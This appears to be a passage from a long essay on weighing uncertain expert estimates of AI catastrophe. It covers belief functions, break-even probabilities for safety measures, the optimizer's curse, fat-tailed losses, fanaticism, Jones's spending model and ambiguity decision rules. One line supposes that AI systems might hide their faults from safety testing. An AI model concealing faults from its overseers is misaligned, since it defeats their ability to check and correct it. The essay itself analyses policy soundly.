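| Evidence against catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Evidence against, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Evidence against, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

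The same two statements therefore give 0.32 as either the lowest figure the evidence supports or the highest it allows, depending on what the experts meant. This is a good reason to ask them, as Lohn advises. It is also a reason not to build triplets from published probabilities, because the people who gave them never said which they meant.

Dempster's rule gives 0.042, which is lower than either expert's estimate, because it treats 50% as the neutral starting point, so 15% and 20% both count as evidence against catastrophe. If both experts instead started at 10% and then raised their estimates to 15% and 20% based on separate evidence, combining that evidence by Bayes' rule gives 28%. An analyst who uses Dempster's rule on AI experts therefore needs to know their starting estimates as well as their final ones.

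Yager's rule has a different weakness, which is that the result can depend on the order in which the analyst combines the experts' evidence. Suppose a third expert has evenly balanced evidence, [0.5, 0.5, 0]. Combining the original two experts and then adding the third gives a Belief of 0.16, while combining the second and third and then adding the first gives 0.09. The analyst can avoid this dependence on order by combining all three at once, which gives 0.015.

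The result of Dempster's rule does not depend on the order in which opinions are combined, but it can be absurd when experts disagree strongly. Suppose one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, another is 99% sure it is concussion, and each gives the remaining 1% to a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis they both allow, so Dempster's rule makes it certain. Yager's rule gives the tumour a Belief of 0.0001 and assigns the rest to ignorance.

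Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence, but AI experts have often read the same papers. Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling of the triplets when experts share evidence. For the experts who are 30% reliable, this gives [0.052, 0.248, 0.7]. The pooled Belief of 0.052 lies between their individual values of 0.045 and 0.06.

### Problems with the brief

Lohn converts a triplet into a probability with the formula C/(C + N), which leaves out ignorance. The triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] therefore gives 25%, even though 0.996 of it is ignorance. He says that ignorance acts as a uniform prior of 0.5, but that would make the probability about 50%, whether the analyst splits the ignorance equally between the two outcomes (0.001 + 0.498) or combines the triplet with a 50% prior by Dempster's rule.

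The formula is most sensitive to small changes when there is least evidence. Moving 0.001 from N to C in that triplet doubles the result from 25% to 50%, and with no evidence at all the formula divides zero by zero. The formula also does not match the example of hard and easy alignment, whose triplet is [0.02, 0.52, 0.46]. Lohn's formula gives 3.7%, but someone who thought the two cases equally likely would say 25%, which is also the result of splitting the ignorance equally.

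For the die, the formula gives 1/3, which is right if the hidden sides resemble the visible ones. Using it for AI catastrophe would mean assuming that undiscovered evidence will favour each side of the argument in the same proportion as the evidence so far. This may be reasonable, but it is a strong assumption.

The choice of formula also affects Lohn's point that the sceptics and the worried group could have the same Belief in catastrophe despite their very different probabilities. His triplets for them are [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. With ignorance split equally, these give about 25% and 50%, which no longer match the groups' answers. Other triplets with equal Belief do match, but the sceptics' ignorance can then be at most 0.2%, because half of it counts towards their 0.1%. Lohn thinks the groups probably did differ in Belief, given the reasons they gave.

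He also makes a smaller mistake about external Bayesianity, which he describes as meaning that the order of combining experts doesn't matter. The property means that pooling the experts' probabilities and then updating gives the same result as updating first and then pooling. Ordinary averaging lacks this property but passes his test. Averaging A with B, and then averaging the result with C, gives C half the weight, and so does averaging A with C, averaging B with C, and then averaging the two results.

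Lohn also says that different combination rules can give strange and varied answers, which he calls an important shortcoming, and that no technique is always preferable. Belief and Plausibility are still attempts to "quantify the unknowable". They may be less accurate than probabilities because analysts have had less practice with them, though they might be more accurate if an expert's reliability is easier to judge than the truth of what the expert says. Lohn's main aim is clearer communication, and asking separately for the evidence on each side helps with that even if no one uses the combination rules.

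He also cites Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on probability and causation, who in 1990 praised belief functions as a rich language for describing evidence. But Pearl said the available methods couldn't turn those descriptions into a coherent basis for decisions, and that simpler likelihood-based methods did as well or better. Pearl also argued that belief functions handle conditional statements badly and that updating them can break basic rules of reasoning.

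A well-known puzzle shows the problem with updating Belief by Dempster's rule. One of three prisoners, A, B and C, will be executed, each with equal probability. A asks the guard to name one of the other two who will go free. If A is the condemned prisoner, nobody knows how the guard chooses between B and C. After either answer, Dempster's rule raises A's Belief that he will be executed from 1/3 to 1/2. But if A knows that both possible answers would raise it to 1/2, he should have been at 1/2 before asking. The probability after an answer could be anything from 0 to 1/2, depending on how the guard chooses, so Belief isn't even a lower bound here.

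### Whether one number is enough

Philosophers disagree about whether a rational person may have a set of probabilities instead of a single number. James Joyce defends sets because evidence is often too unspecific to support any particular number. Someone who knows that a coin is fair has good reason to give heads a 50% chance, but someone who knows nothing about how the coin is weighted has no evidence that favours 50% over 40% or 70%.

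A defender of sharp probabilities can reply that one number doesn't have to represent everything a person knows. Two people might both give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads but react differently to seven heads in a row. The person who knows the coin is fair stays at 50%, while someone who began by treating every possible weighting as equally likely moves to 8/9, or about 89%. A single probability distribution for each person can therefore express the difference, without a set of distributions.

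But treating every weighting as equally likely is a definite opinion. It implies a 1 in 11 chance that ten tosses of the coin will all be heads, compared with 1 in 1,024 for a fair coin. Someone who knows nothing about the coin has no evidence for the 1 in 11 either.

Adam Elga argues for sharp numbers using a pair of bets on an uncertain claim, offered one after the other. The first loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5, so it would be foolish to refuse both. The first bet is favourable at any sharp probability below 60%, and the second at any above 40%, so a person with a sharp probability will always accept at least one. Someone with a set of probabilities running from 10% to 80% can't say that either bet is favourable, and may turn down both. Elga thinks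 no satisfactory account of sets rules this out. Defenders of sets have proposed decision rules that do, and the dispute is partly about whether those rules are acceptable.

Using a set of probabilities can also make it hard to learn from evidence. If a person's set contains every probability between 0 and 1, evidence that multiplies all the odds by ten leaves the set unchanged. To learn anything, the person has to start with a narrower set, and choosing its limits takes the same kind of unsupported judgment that Joyce objects to in a sharp number. Even then, the same evidence would change a set from 0.1% to 25% into one from about 1% to 77%, which is wider in percentage points but has a smaller ratio between its limits.

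The case for giving a set of probabilities is stronger for someone writing a report than for someone making a bet. Elga's argument is about one person's choices, but a panel whose members give 0.1% and 25% has no single opinion to report, and it loses no money by publishing both numbers. Elga's argument does apply to the official who has to use those numbers to approve or reject a safety measure.

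## Finding the probability at which a decision changes

An official deciding whether to approve a safety measure often does not need an exact probability of catastrophe. They only need to know whether the probability is above or below the break-even probability, the point at which the measure becomes worth its cost.

Suppose a measure costs c and removes a share r of the risk, and the catastrophe would cause a loss of L, in the same units as c. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the measure lowers it by rp, which saves rpL on average. The measure is worth its cost if rpL is greater than c, so the break-even probability is:

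p* = c/(rL)

For example, suppose outside audits of AI companies cost 1 unit and remove 20% of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost 100 units. The break-even probability is 1/(0.2 × 100), or 5%. The 2023 study's sceptics put the probability of catastrophe below this, at 0.1%, and its worried group put it above, at 25%, so whether to require audits depends on which group is right. If a catastrophe would cost 10,000 units, the break-even probability drops to 0.05%. Both groups should then support the audits, even though their estimates differ by a factor of 250.

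| Share of the risk removed | Loss of 100 | Loss of 1,000 | Loss of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 40% | 2.5% | 0.25% | 0.025% |

The break-even probabilities in this table differ by a factor of 800, which is more than the gap between the two groups' estimates. So people who agree about the risk can still disagree about whether a measure is worth taking, because they disagree about how well it would work or how bad the catastrophe would be.

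When an estimate is close to the break-even probability, a small error in it can change the decision but loses little. At Carlsmith's 5.1%, the audits save 1.02 and cost 1, so rejecting them loses only 0.02. If all his values were ten percentage points too low, the risk would be 12.7% and rejecting the audits would lose 1.54. An analyst should therefore check whether the estimate could cross the break-even probability and how far past it the estimate could plausibly go.

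### Measures that might fail or backfire

The share of the risk that a measure would remove, r, is uncertain. If r is unrelated to the size of the risk, its mean is enough to calculate the break-even probability. Suppose the audits have a 60% chance of removing 40% of the risk, and a 40% chance of adding 10% to it by giving companies false confidence. The mean of r is still 20%, so the break-even probability is still 5%.

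If the mean of r is negative, no probability of catastrophe can justify the measure. The attempted research ban in the earlier survival example raised the probability of doom from 6.25% to 7%, so its r was −12%. A larger loss is a stronger reason to reject such a measure.

The mean of r isn't enough if the measure works better in some situations than in others. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 25%, and the audits remove 40% of it in one case and nothing in the other. With a loss of 100, the audits reduce the expected loss by 5 if they work in the dangerous case, but by only 0.02 if they work in the safe one. Ordinary testing might work mainly in the safe case, if it catches faults in systems that behave openly but misses them in systems that hide their faults.

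### What it is worth to learn more

For a single choice based on expected value, only the mean probability matters, because the expected saving is proportional to p. Someone who is sure the risk is 12.55% should value the audits exactly as much as someone who thinks it is equally likely to be 0.1% or 25%. With the original values of c = 1, r = 0.2 and L = 100, both expect to save 2.51 at a cost of 1, for a net gain of 1.51.

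An official who used the geometric mean of odds instead would get 1.8% and reject the audits.

The spread matters if the official can learn more before choosing. If they could find out which figure was right, they would require audits at 25%, for a net gain of 4, and do nothing at 0.1%. The average gain would be 2.00, which is 0.49 more than they would get by requiring audits without knowing. The value of information is therefore up to 0.49. All of it comes from the half of cases where the official would otherwise have lost 0.98 on unnecessary audits. The same research would be worth nothing to someone who is sure of 12.55%.

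Research has no value for a decision it can't change. If the loss is 10,000, the official should require the audits at either figure. Research that isn't reliable enough can also have no value. Suppose a study's result is either "low" or "high" and is right 80% of the time. After a "low" result, the official still gives a 20% chance to the 25% figure, so the mean risk is 5.08%. This is just above the break-even probability, so the official requires the audits whatever the result. A study that is right 90% of the time lowers the mean to 2.6% after a "low" result and is worth 0.24.

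The delay from waiting for research can also be a greater loss than the money spent on the research. If the official waits for perfect knowledge, and the delay reduces the share of the risk that the audits remove from 20% to less than about 16%, requiring the audits immediately would have been better.

A question can matter to a debate without affecting a decision. In the earlier made-up crux about safety testers, neither answer would move the worried participant or the sceptic across 5%, so neither would change their views on the audits.

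### The optimizer's curse

Officials usually choose from several measures, and the one with the highest estimated benefit is likely to deliver less than estimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that this happens even if every estimate is right on average, because some estimates are too high by chance, and those are the most likely to rank highest.

Suppose three options are equally good, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1. On average, the option with the highest estimate is overestimated by 0.85. With 30 such options, the average overestimate is about 2. It is smaller when the options' true values differ. For three options, it is 0.54 if the true values are one unit apart and 0.07 if they are three units apart. Smith and Winkler published these last two figures in 2007 to correct their original paper, which gave 0.22 and 0.00 because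 of an error in their simulation.

The curse makes break-even probabilities too low. Suppose an official compares 30 measures that each remove 20% of the risk, but the estimates of how much they remove have a standard deviation of ten percentage points. The measure with the highest estimate will seem to remove about 40%. If it costs 1 and the catastrophe would cause a loss of 100, its break-even probability will seem to be 2.5% when it is really 5%.

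The usual remedy is to move each estimate towards a prior, which is what the analyst would have expected before seeing it:

adjusted estimate = prior mean + w × (estimate − prior mean)

The weight w is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the error, so less reliable estimates move further. Suppose measures of this kind typically remove 10% of a risk, with a standard deviation of five points. A careful study with an error of 2.5 points estimates that measure A removes 20%. A rough study with an error of ten points estimates that measure B removes 40%. The weights are 0.8 and 0.2, so the adjusted estimates are 18% for A and 16% for B. The official who trusted the original estimates would have wrongly chosen B and expected too much from it. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* pointed to research showing that this can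 happen whenever some estimates are much less reliable than others.

Choosing the prior is harder. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can estimate a prior from the whole group of options. This works well if many similar options have a track record. No safety measure has a measured effect on existential catastrophe, so the prior is partly a guess. An analyst should try several priors and see whether the same measure still ranks first.

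### When the size of the loss has no clear limit

So far L has been a single number, but catastrophes vary in size, so the formula should use the mean loss. This can be very hard to estimate if losses follow a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is x^−a. The exponent a controls how quickly larger losses become rarer. The table assumes that the smallest loss is 1.

| Exponent | Median loss | Mean loss | Chance of a loss over 100 |
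|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.6 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 1.1 | 1.9 | 11 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 2 | Infinite | 1% |

The typical loss hardly changes from row to row, but the mean rises from 3 to 11 and then becomes infinite, as it is for any exponent of 1 or below. At an exponent of 1.1, a quarter of the mean comes from losses over a million, which happen about once in four million events. A record of a thousand events would almost certainly include none of these losses.

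In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argues that climate policy has a problem of this kind. He considers how much people today should give up to provide one more unit of consumption in the future. An extra unit is worth more to poorer people, so the answer depends heavily on the chance that people in the future will be extremely poor.

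If future growth followed a normal distribution and economists knew exactly how variable it was, the probability of a disaster would fall with its severity faster than the value of an extra unit of consumption rose, and the average value of an extra unit would be finite. But economists have to infer the variability from a limited number of observations. Allowing for this turns the normal distribution into a Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails. The probability of a disaster then falls too slowly to offset the rising value of an extra unit, and the average is infinite however many observations there are. This is the core of Weitzman's dismal theorem.

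Setting a limit on how bad things can get makes the average finite. Weitzman sets this limit by tying the lowest possible consumption to the value people put on avoiding death or the end of civilisation. If that value is 100 times annual consumption, the lowest possible consumption is about 1% of today's, and if it is 1,000 times, about 0.1%. But the average grows without bound as the value rises, and nobody knows the right value. The Pareto distribution has the same problem. With an exponent of 0.5, capping losses at 10,000 gives an average of 199, while capping them at a million gives 1,999. Weitzman thinks only strong prior knowledge that limits the total damage can legitimately solve this problem.

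In reply, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) agrees that economists should take extreme outcomes seriously but finds the theorem's assumptions too strong. One assumption is that an extra unit of consumption becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. A society that believed this would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however unlikely it was to hit the Earth. Nordhaus also notes that the theorem includes no policies. If no policy can prevent the worst outcomes, those outcomes give no reason to prefer one policy to another. In the break-even formula, this is the case where L is enormous but r is zero.

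Nordhaus also tested whether real disasters have tails fat enough for the theorem. Using falls in national output in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 and a second set of data, he estimated Pareto exponents between about 2.3 and 4.5. With an exponent of 3, he calculated that the average would become infinite only if relative risk aversion was at least 4, more than economists normally observe. (Relative risk aversion measures how quickly an extra unit gains value as people become poorer.)

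His threshold seems to be too high by one. With an exponent of 3, halving the level of consumption makes a disaster eight times rarer. With a risk aversion of 3, it also makes an extra unit of consumption eight times as valuable, so each halving adds the same amount to the average, which grows without limit. For his lowest exponents, the threshold is therefore about 2.3, not much above the value of 2 that Weitzman considers plausible. The data are also weak evidence about AI, because no country in them lost everything.

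Later evidence on climate change is mixed. Anthoff and Tol tested estimates of the damage from carbon emissions and found that two of three economic models didn't support the theorem. The third supported it at low discount rates, and they couldn't rule it out using a wider set of published estimates. Weitzman (2011) told his critics that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to the particular form he gave them.

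### Very small probabilities of vast losses

If L can be arbitrarily large, the break-even probability can be arbitrarily small. For a loss of 10²⁰, a measure that costs 1 and removes 20% of the risk breaks even at a probability of 5 in 10²⁰. Philosophers illustrate the problem with Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises to use magic to save an enormous number of lives in return. However unlikely the victim thinks this is, the stranger can name a number large enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet.

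Fanaticism is the view that a tiny chance of a large enough gain is always better than a certain gain of any fixed size. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* rejects this view because it implies that people should take actions that almost certainly won't work.

But rejecting fanaticism has drawbacks too. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9% of the time. He then keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the chance by 0.999. Each trade seems well worth taking, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living past that night.

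To avoid ending up there, a person has to either refuse one of the trades, even though it offers far more life at almost no extra risk, or deny that a series of improvements leads to something better. Beckstead and Thomas call a person who refuses "timid".

One way to be timid is to ignore any outcome with a probability below some threshold, such as one in a million. Which outcomes fall below it depends on how finely people describe them. A 1% risk of AI catastrophe consists of many more specific possibilities, each with its own date and cause. If someone divides it into 20,000 equally likely ones, each has a probability of one in two million, so they would all be ignored. Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better version, in which people rank all the outcomes from worst to best and ignore only the extremes, except to break ties.

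They argue that even this version can go wrong. Suppose a device has a 10% chance of being activated, and saves 1,000 lives if it is. Engineers can make it save 10,000 lives instead, but it will then malfunction 1% of the time and save only 999. This is clearly an improvement. They can repeat the change, each time multiplying the lives saved by ten but saving one fewer in a malfunction. After 1,000 improvements, the device has a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number of lives, but saves nobody if it malfunctions. A timid theory can imply that this is no better than the original device, even though every change was an improvement.

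Fanaticism also has serious problems. Beckstead and Thomas argue that fanatics would prefer any chance of an infinite gain, however small, to any finite gain, and that fanaticism conflicts with very plausible principles about when one gamble is better than another.

Christian Tarsney, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, argues that these all-or-nothing gambles are a poor model of existential risk. A forum summary of his paper *Against Anti-Fanaticism* explains that people usually choose between a small shift in the chance of catastrophe and a modest improvement in every outcome. Tarsney shows that someone who always prefers the modest improvement can end up worse off after a series of choices that each seem better, unless they give up some very plausible principles. He suggests that people could allow either choice in such cases, and doesn't conclude that they must be fanatics.

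Ignoring small probabilities would do little to settle decisions about AI, because the sceptics' estimate of 0.1% is a thousand times higher than a threshold of one in a million. The effect of one person's work might be below the threshold, but groups would make bad decisions if each member applied the rule. If a million people could each reduce the risk by one in ten million, each of them would decide not to bother, although together they could reduce it by ten percentage points.

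A better defence against the mugger is to believe larger promises less, which also works against the optimizer's curse. If each tenfold increase in the number of lives promised makes the promise a hundred times less credible, naming a larger number makes the offer worse. This doesn't refute fanaticism, because some vast gains might be more credible than that, but it does explain why people can reasonably refuse the mugger.

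Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, have a different reason for keeping vast numbers out of government decisions. Counting all future generations would justify reducing existential risk even if this required extreme sacrifices from people alive now, which democratic governments can't accept. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already shows governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

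### How much to spend on reducing AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones estimates the right amount of spending, counting only the benefits to people alive today. US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

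In Jones's baseline, AI has a 1% chance of causing human extinction, which would happen after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Each further dollar achieves less than the one before. Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He then changes one assumption at a time.

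| Assumption | Best share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Preventing one death is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran ten million simulations, with the risk drawn evenly from 0% to 2% and wide ranges for the other main inputs. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations and zero in one third, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. When the risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. These averages assume that the inputs in each simulation are known before the spending is chosen. The best budget for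 a government that has to set one without knowing them could be higher or lower.

The results also seem to rest on a mistake about units. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP costs about $85,000 per person and lowers the risk by 0.25 percentage points. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000 to each person, so the spending shouldn't be worthwhile. The March 2025 version of the model appears to count ten years of lost consumption as one. Correcting this has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten, so the risk would have to be 10%, rather than 1%, to justify spending 15.8% of GDP.

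Jones's condition for any spending to be worthwhile implies a break-even probability of roughly 0.3%, or roughly 3% with the full cost included. Both figures are between the sceptics' estimate and the worried group's, although those estimates cover the period to 2100 and Jones considers a single danger about ten years away. Including the full cost matters most to people whose estimates are between 0.3% and 3%, because for them it changes the answer from spending something to spending nothing.

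In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid existential risk, even at the very low risk estimates they attribute to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. But this figure assumes that the spending eliminates the risk entirely. Governments can't do that, so they would have to multiply the benefit by the share of the risk that their spending would remove.

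## Choosing when only a range of probabilities can be defended

A break-even probability settles a decision only if the official can tell whether the risk is above or below it. If the break-even probability is 5% and the defensible estimates run from 0.1% to 25%, the official can't tell, and the two ways of pooling those estimates give results on opposite sides of 5%. Decision theorists have therefore proposed rules that use a set of probabilities without first pooling them into one.

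### Ellsberg's urns and a tennis match

Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) describes bets that many reasonable people make and that no single probability can explain. In one example, one urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A player wins $100 for drawing a named colour. Most people would rather draw from the known urn, whether the winning colour is red or black. If they were acting on probabilities, they would have to think that red and black each had less than a 50% chance in the unknown urn, which is impossible because the two chances must add up to 100%.

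His more famous example uses one urn with 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions.

| The bet wins if the ball is | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Black | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 |

Most people prefer betting on red to betting on black, but also prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) reports that experiments have confirmed this pattern. The first preference suggests that people think red is more likely than black. The second suggests the opposite, since yellow wins in both of those bets.

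Leonard Savage had shown that anyone who follows certain axioms of rational choice acts as if they had one probability for each event. When Ellsberg tried the bets on him, Savage broke his own axioms. Some of the others who broke them felt guilty and reconsidered, but some kept their choices even after seeing the conflict. This shows that the preference for known chances is more than carelessness, though it doesn't prove the axioms wrong, because intelligent people can share a mistake.

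The philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin gave a less artificial example in 1982. A woman can bet on three tennis matches. She knows the players in the first match very well and expects it to be very even. She knows nothing about the players in the second. In the third, she has heard that one player is excellent and the other is an amateur, but not which is which. She would give each player a 50% chance in all three matches, but she might reasonably bet only on the first.

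Gärdenfors and Sahlin proposed that people discard the probabilities that rest on too little evidence, and then judge each option by its worst expected result under those that remain. How much evidence is enough depends on how much risk the person is willing to take.

### Three options and five rules

The rules are easiest to compare on one problem. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 units, and an official can do nothing, adopt moderate safeguards or adopt strict ones. The moderate safeguards are the outside audits from the earlier example, which cost 1 and remove 20% of the risk. The strict ones, such as a licence for every large AI system, cost 8 and remove 60%. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the expected losses are:

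- **Nothing:** 100p
- **Moderate:** 1 + 80p
- **Strict:** 8 + 40p

Doing nothing is best if the probability of catastrophe is below 5%, moderate safeguards are best from 5% to 17.5%, and strict ones are best above that. An official who uses the geometric mean of odds, 1.8%, should therefore do nothing, and one who uses the arithmetic mean, 12.55%, should choose moderate safeguards. An official who won't commit to a single figure between 0.1% and 25% has to compare the options across the whole range.

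| Option | Expected loss at 0.1% | Expected loss at 25% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 25 | 7 |
| Moderate | 1.08 | 21 | 3 |
| Strict | 8.04 | 18 | 7.94 |

In the formulas below, L(a, p) is the expected loss from option a at probability p, and max and min range over every p in the set.

**Least worst-case expected loss** means choosing the option with the smallest max L(a, p), which here is strict safeguards, at 18. In 1989 the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that people whose preferences satisfy certain axioms choose as if they followed this rule with some set of probabilities. The most distinctive axiom is uncertainty aversion: if two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. For example, someone may be indifferent between betting on red and betting on black in Ellsberg's unknown urn. But if they toss a fair coin to decide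 which colour to bet on, their chance of winning is 50% regardless of the mix of colours in the urn.

**Minimax regret** means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret is how much worse it does than the best option at the same probability, or L(a, p) minus the smallest L(b, p) among all options b. Moderate safeguards have a regret of 3 at 25%, where strict safeguards do best, and 0.98 at 0.1%, where doing nothing does best. Their largest regret is 3, while the other two options each have a largest regret of 7 or more, so this rule selects moderate safeguards.

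This result depends on whom the official is compared with. The calculation compares the official with someone who knows the right probability. It could instead use someone who knows whether the catastrophe would happen without safeguards, and who therefore adopts strict safeguards if it would and does nothing otherwise. That person's expected loss is 48p, or 12 at a probability of 25%. The largest regrets are then 13 for doing nothing, 9 for moderate safeguards and 7.99 for strict ones, so the official should choose strict safeguards. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, compares several models of minimax regret, and an analyst who uses the rule has to say which model they are using.

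**The Hurwicz mixture.** In 1951, the economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested giving some weight to the best case as well as the worst. Under his rule, the official chooses the option with the smallest h × max L(a, p) + (1 − h) × min L(a, p), where h is the degree of pessimism, from 0 to 1. At h = 1 this is the worst-case rule. In this example, all three expected losses rise at a constant rate with p, so the Hurwicz rule gives the same answer as using the single probability h × 25% + (1 − h) × 0.1%. Equal weights give 12.55%, which leads to moderate safeguards. The official would choose strict safeguards only with h above about 0.7, and would do nothing only with h below about 0.2.

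Ellsberg's own rule, which combines the worst case with a best estimate, has the same effect here. With Carlsmith's 5.1% as the best estimate, weighting the two equally gives 15.05%, which supports moderate safeguards. So an official who uses either rule to avoid choosing a probability is still, in practice, acting on one.

**Permissibility under some probability.** An option is allowed if, for at least one p in the set, no other option has a smaller expected loss. All three options pass, so the official may choose any of them. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) calls this the Liberal rule and compares it with the more permissive Maximal rule, which forbids an option only if one alternative is better at every probability in the set. The two rules differ on a compromise measure with an expected loss of 5 + 60p. Moderate safeguards are better than the compromise when p is below 20%,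 and strict ones are better when p is above 15%, so the compromise is never the best option and the Liberal rule forbids it. The Maximal rule allows it because no single option is better across the whole range.

The options the Liberal rule allows also depend on whether the set includes the values between 0.1% and 25%. If the set contains only those two figures, the rule forbids moderate safeguards, even though they have the lowest loss on average, because doing nothing is best at 0.1% and strict safeguards are best at 25%. Many philosophers, following Isaac Levi, think a set should always include the values in between.

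**The smooth ambiguity model.** Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed giving every probability in the set a weight. Each option f has the value:

V(f) = E_μ[φ(E_π[u(f)])]

The person works out the option's expected utility u under each possible probability π, transforms each result with a function φ, and averages the transformed results using the weights μ. If φ is a straight line, this is the same as using the mean probability. If φ is concave, bad results count for more, and the answer gets closer to that of the worst-case rule as φ curves more sharply.

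A simple way to do this with losses is to square each expected loss before averaging. If the official gives 0.1% and 25% equal weight, the average squares are about 313 for doing nothing, 221 for moderate safeguards and 194 for strict ones, so strict safeguards are best. To prefer strict safeguards to moderate ones, the official would have to give the 25% figure a weight of at least 70% without squaring, but 35% is enough with it.

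Klibanoff and colleagues argue that even someone who can supply the weights may have reason to keep a set of probabilities rather than just take the mean. In their view, a 20% guess about which expert is best informed is less solid than a 20% chance in a lottery, and a person may want to be more cautious about the guess. Their original derivation of the model starts from people's preferences among bets on which probability is right, but nobody could settle such a bet about human extinction. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, derived the model from preferences among more ordinary gambles. However, they examine the special case where the person believes that data could reveal the true probabilities, which is also doubtful for a catastrophe that can happen only once.

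### Moving the end of the range

Suppose a reviewer persuades the official that no probability above 10% can be defended, so the range runs from 0.1% to 10%. The table shows what each rule then recommends. The Hurwicz and smooth rules give equal weight to the two ends of the range.

| Rule | Range ends at 25% | Range ends at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case expected loss | Strict | Moderate |
| Minimax regret | Moderate | Moderate |
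| Hurwicz | Moderate | Moderate |
| Best under some probability | Any of the three | Nothing or moderate |
| Smooth, with squared losses | Strict | Moderate |

The worst-case rule now favours moderate safeguards, which lose at most 9, compared with 10 for doing nothing and 12 for strict safeguards. The official's best estimate may not have changed. The rule was supposed to protect the decision from an unstable estimate, but the decision now depends on an unstable endpoint of the range instead.

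When the range ends at 10%, the regret rule favors moderate safeguards by a tiny margin, because their largest regret is 0.98, compared with 1 for doing nothing. If the range ended at 9.8%, the official should do nothing under this rule. As the top of the range rises from zero, the recommended option changes at 5% and 17.5% under the worst-case rule, and at about 9.9% and 37% under the regret rule. The regret rule is therefore more stable than the worst-case rule when the top is around 25%, but less stable when it is around 10%.

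The top of a range is often the number with the least support. If the official had set the top at 55%, the worried group's highest final estimate, instead of 25%, even the regret rule would have favoured strict safeguards, so one participant's estimate could have determined the policy.

Klibanoff and colleagues object that in Gilboa and Schmeidler's model, a wider range of probabilities can mean that someone knows less, is more cautious, or both. If one agency uses a range that ends at 10% and another uses one that ends at 25%, an outsider can't tell whether they disagree about AI or about how careful a government should be. An analyst should therefore set the range before seeing which option it favours, and report the values at which the choice changes. Gärdenfors and Sahlin's method at least requires the official to explain why they discarded a figure, although there is no agreed standard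 for how reliable a figure has to be.

### Options that nobody chooses

The standard objection to minimax regret is that adding an option nobody chooses can change which of the others it ranks best. Suppose someone proposes a moratorium that imposes a loss of 11 and removes 96% of the risk, for an expected loss of 11 + 4p. When p is 25%, its expected loss is only 12, which raises the regret of every other option at that probability.

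| Option | Largest regret without the moratorium | Largest regret with it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | 13 |
| Moderate | 3 | 9 |
| Strict | 7.94 | 7.94 |
| Moratorium | | 10.9 |

The official rejects the moratorium but switches from moderate safeguards to strict ones. A lobbyist who wanted strict safeguards could get them by proposing a moratorium that nobody would adopt.

A defender of the rule can reply that the official learned from the proposal how much loss was avoidable. Regret measures missed opportunities, so it should depend on which options were available. Stoye treats this kind of switching as the mark of ambiguity in a person's choices, since someone who maximised expected utility with a single probability would never do it. But the reply is weaker if the moratorium was never politically possible. Before using the rule, an official should exclude options that nobody could carry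 out, then check whether removing any of the losing options changes the choice.

### Extreme caution

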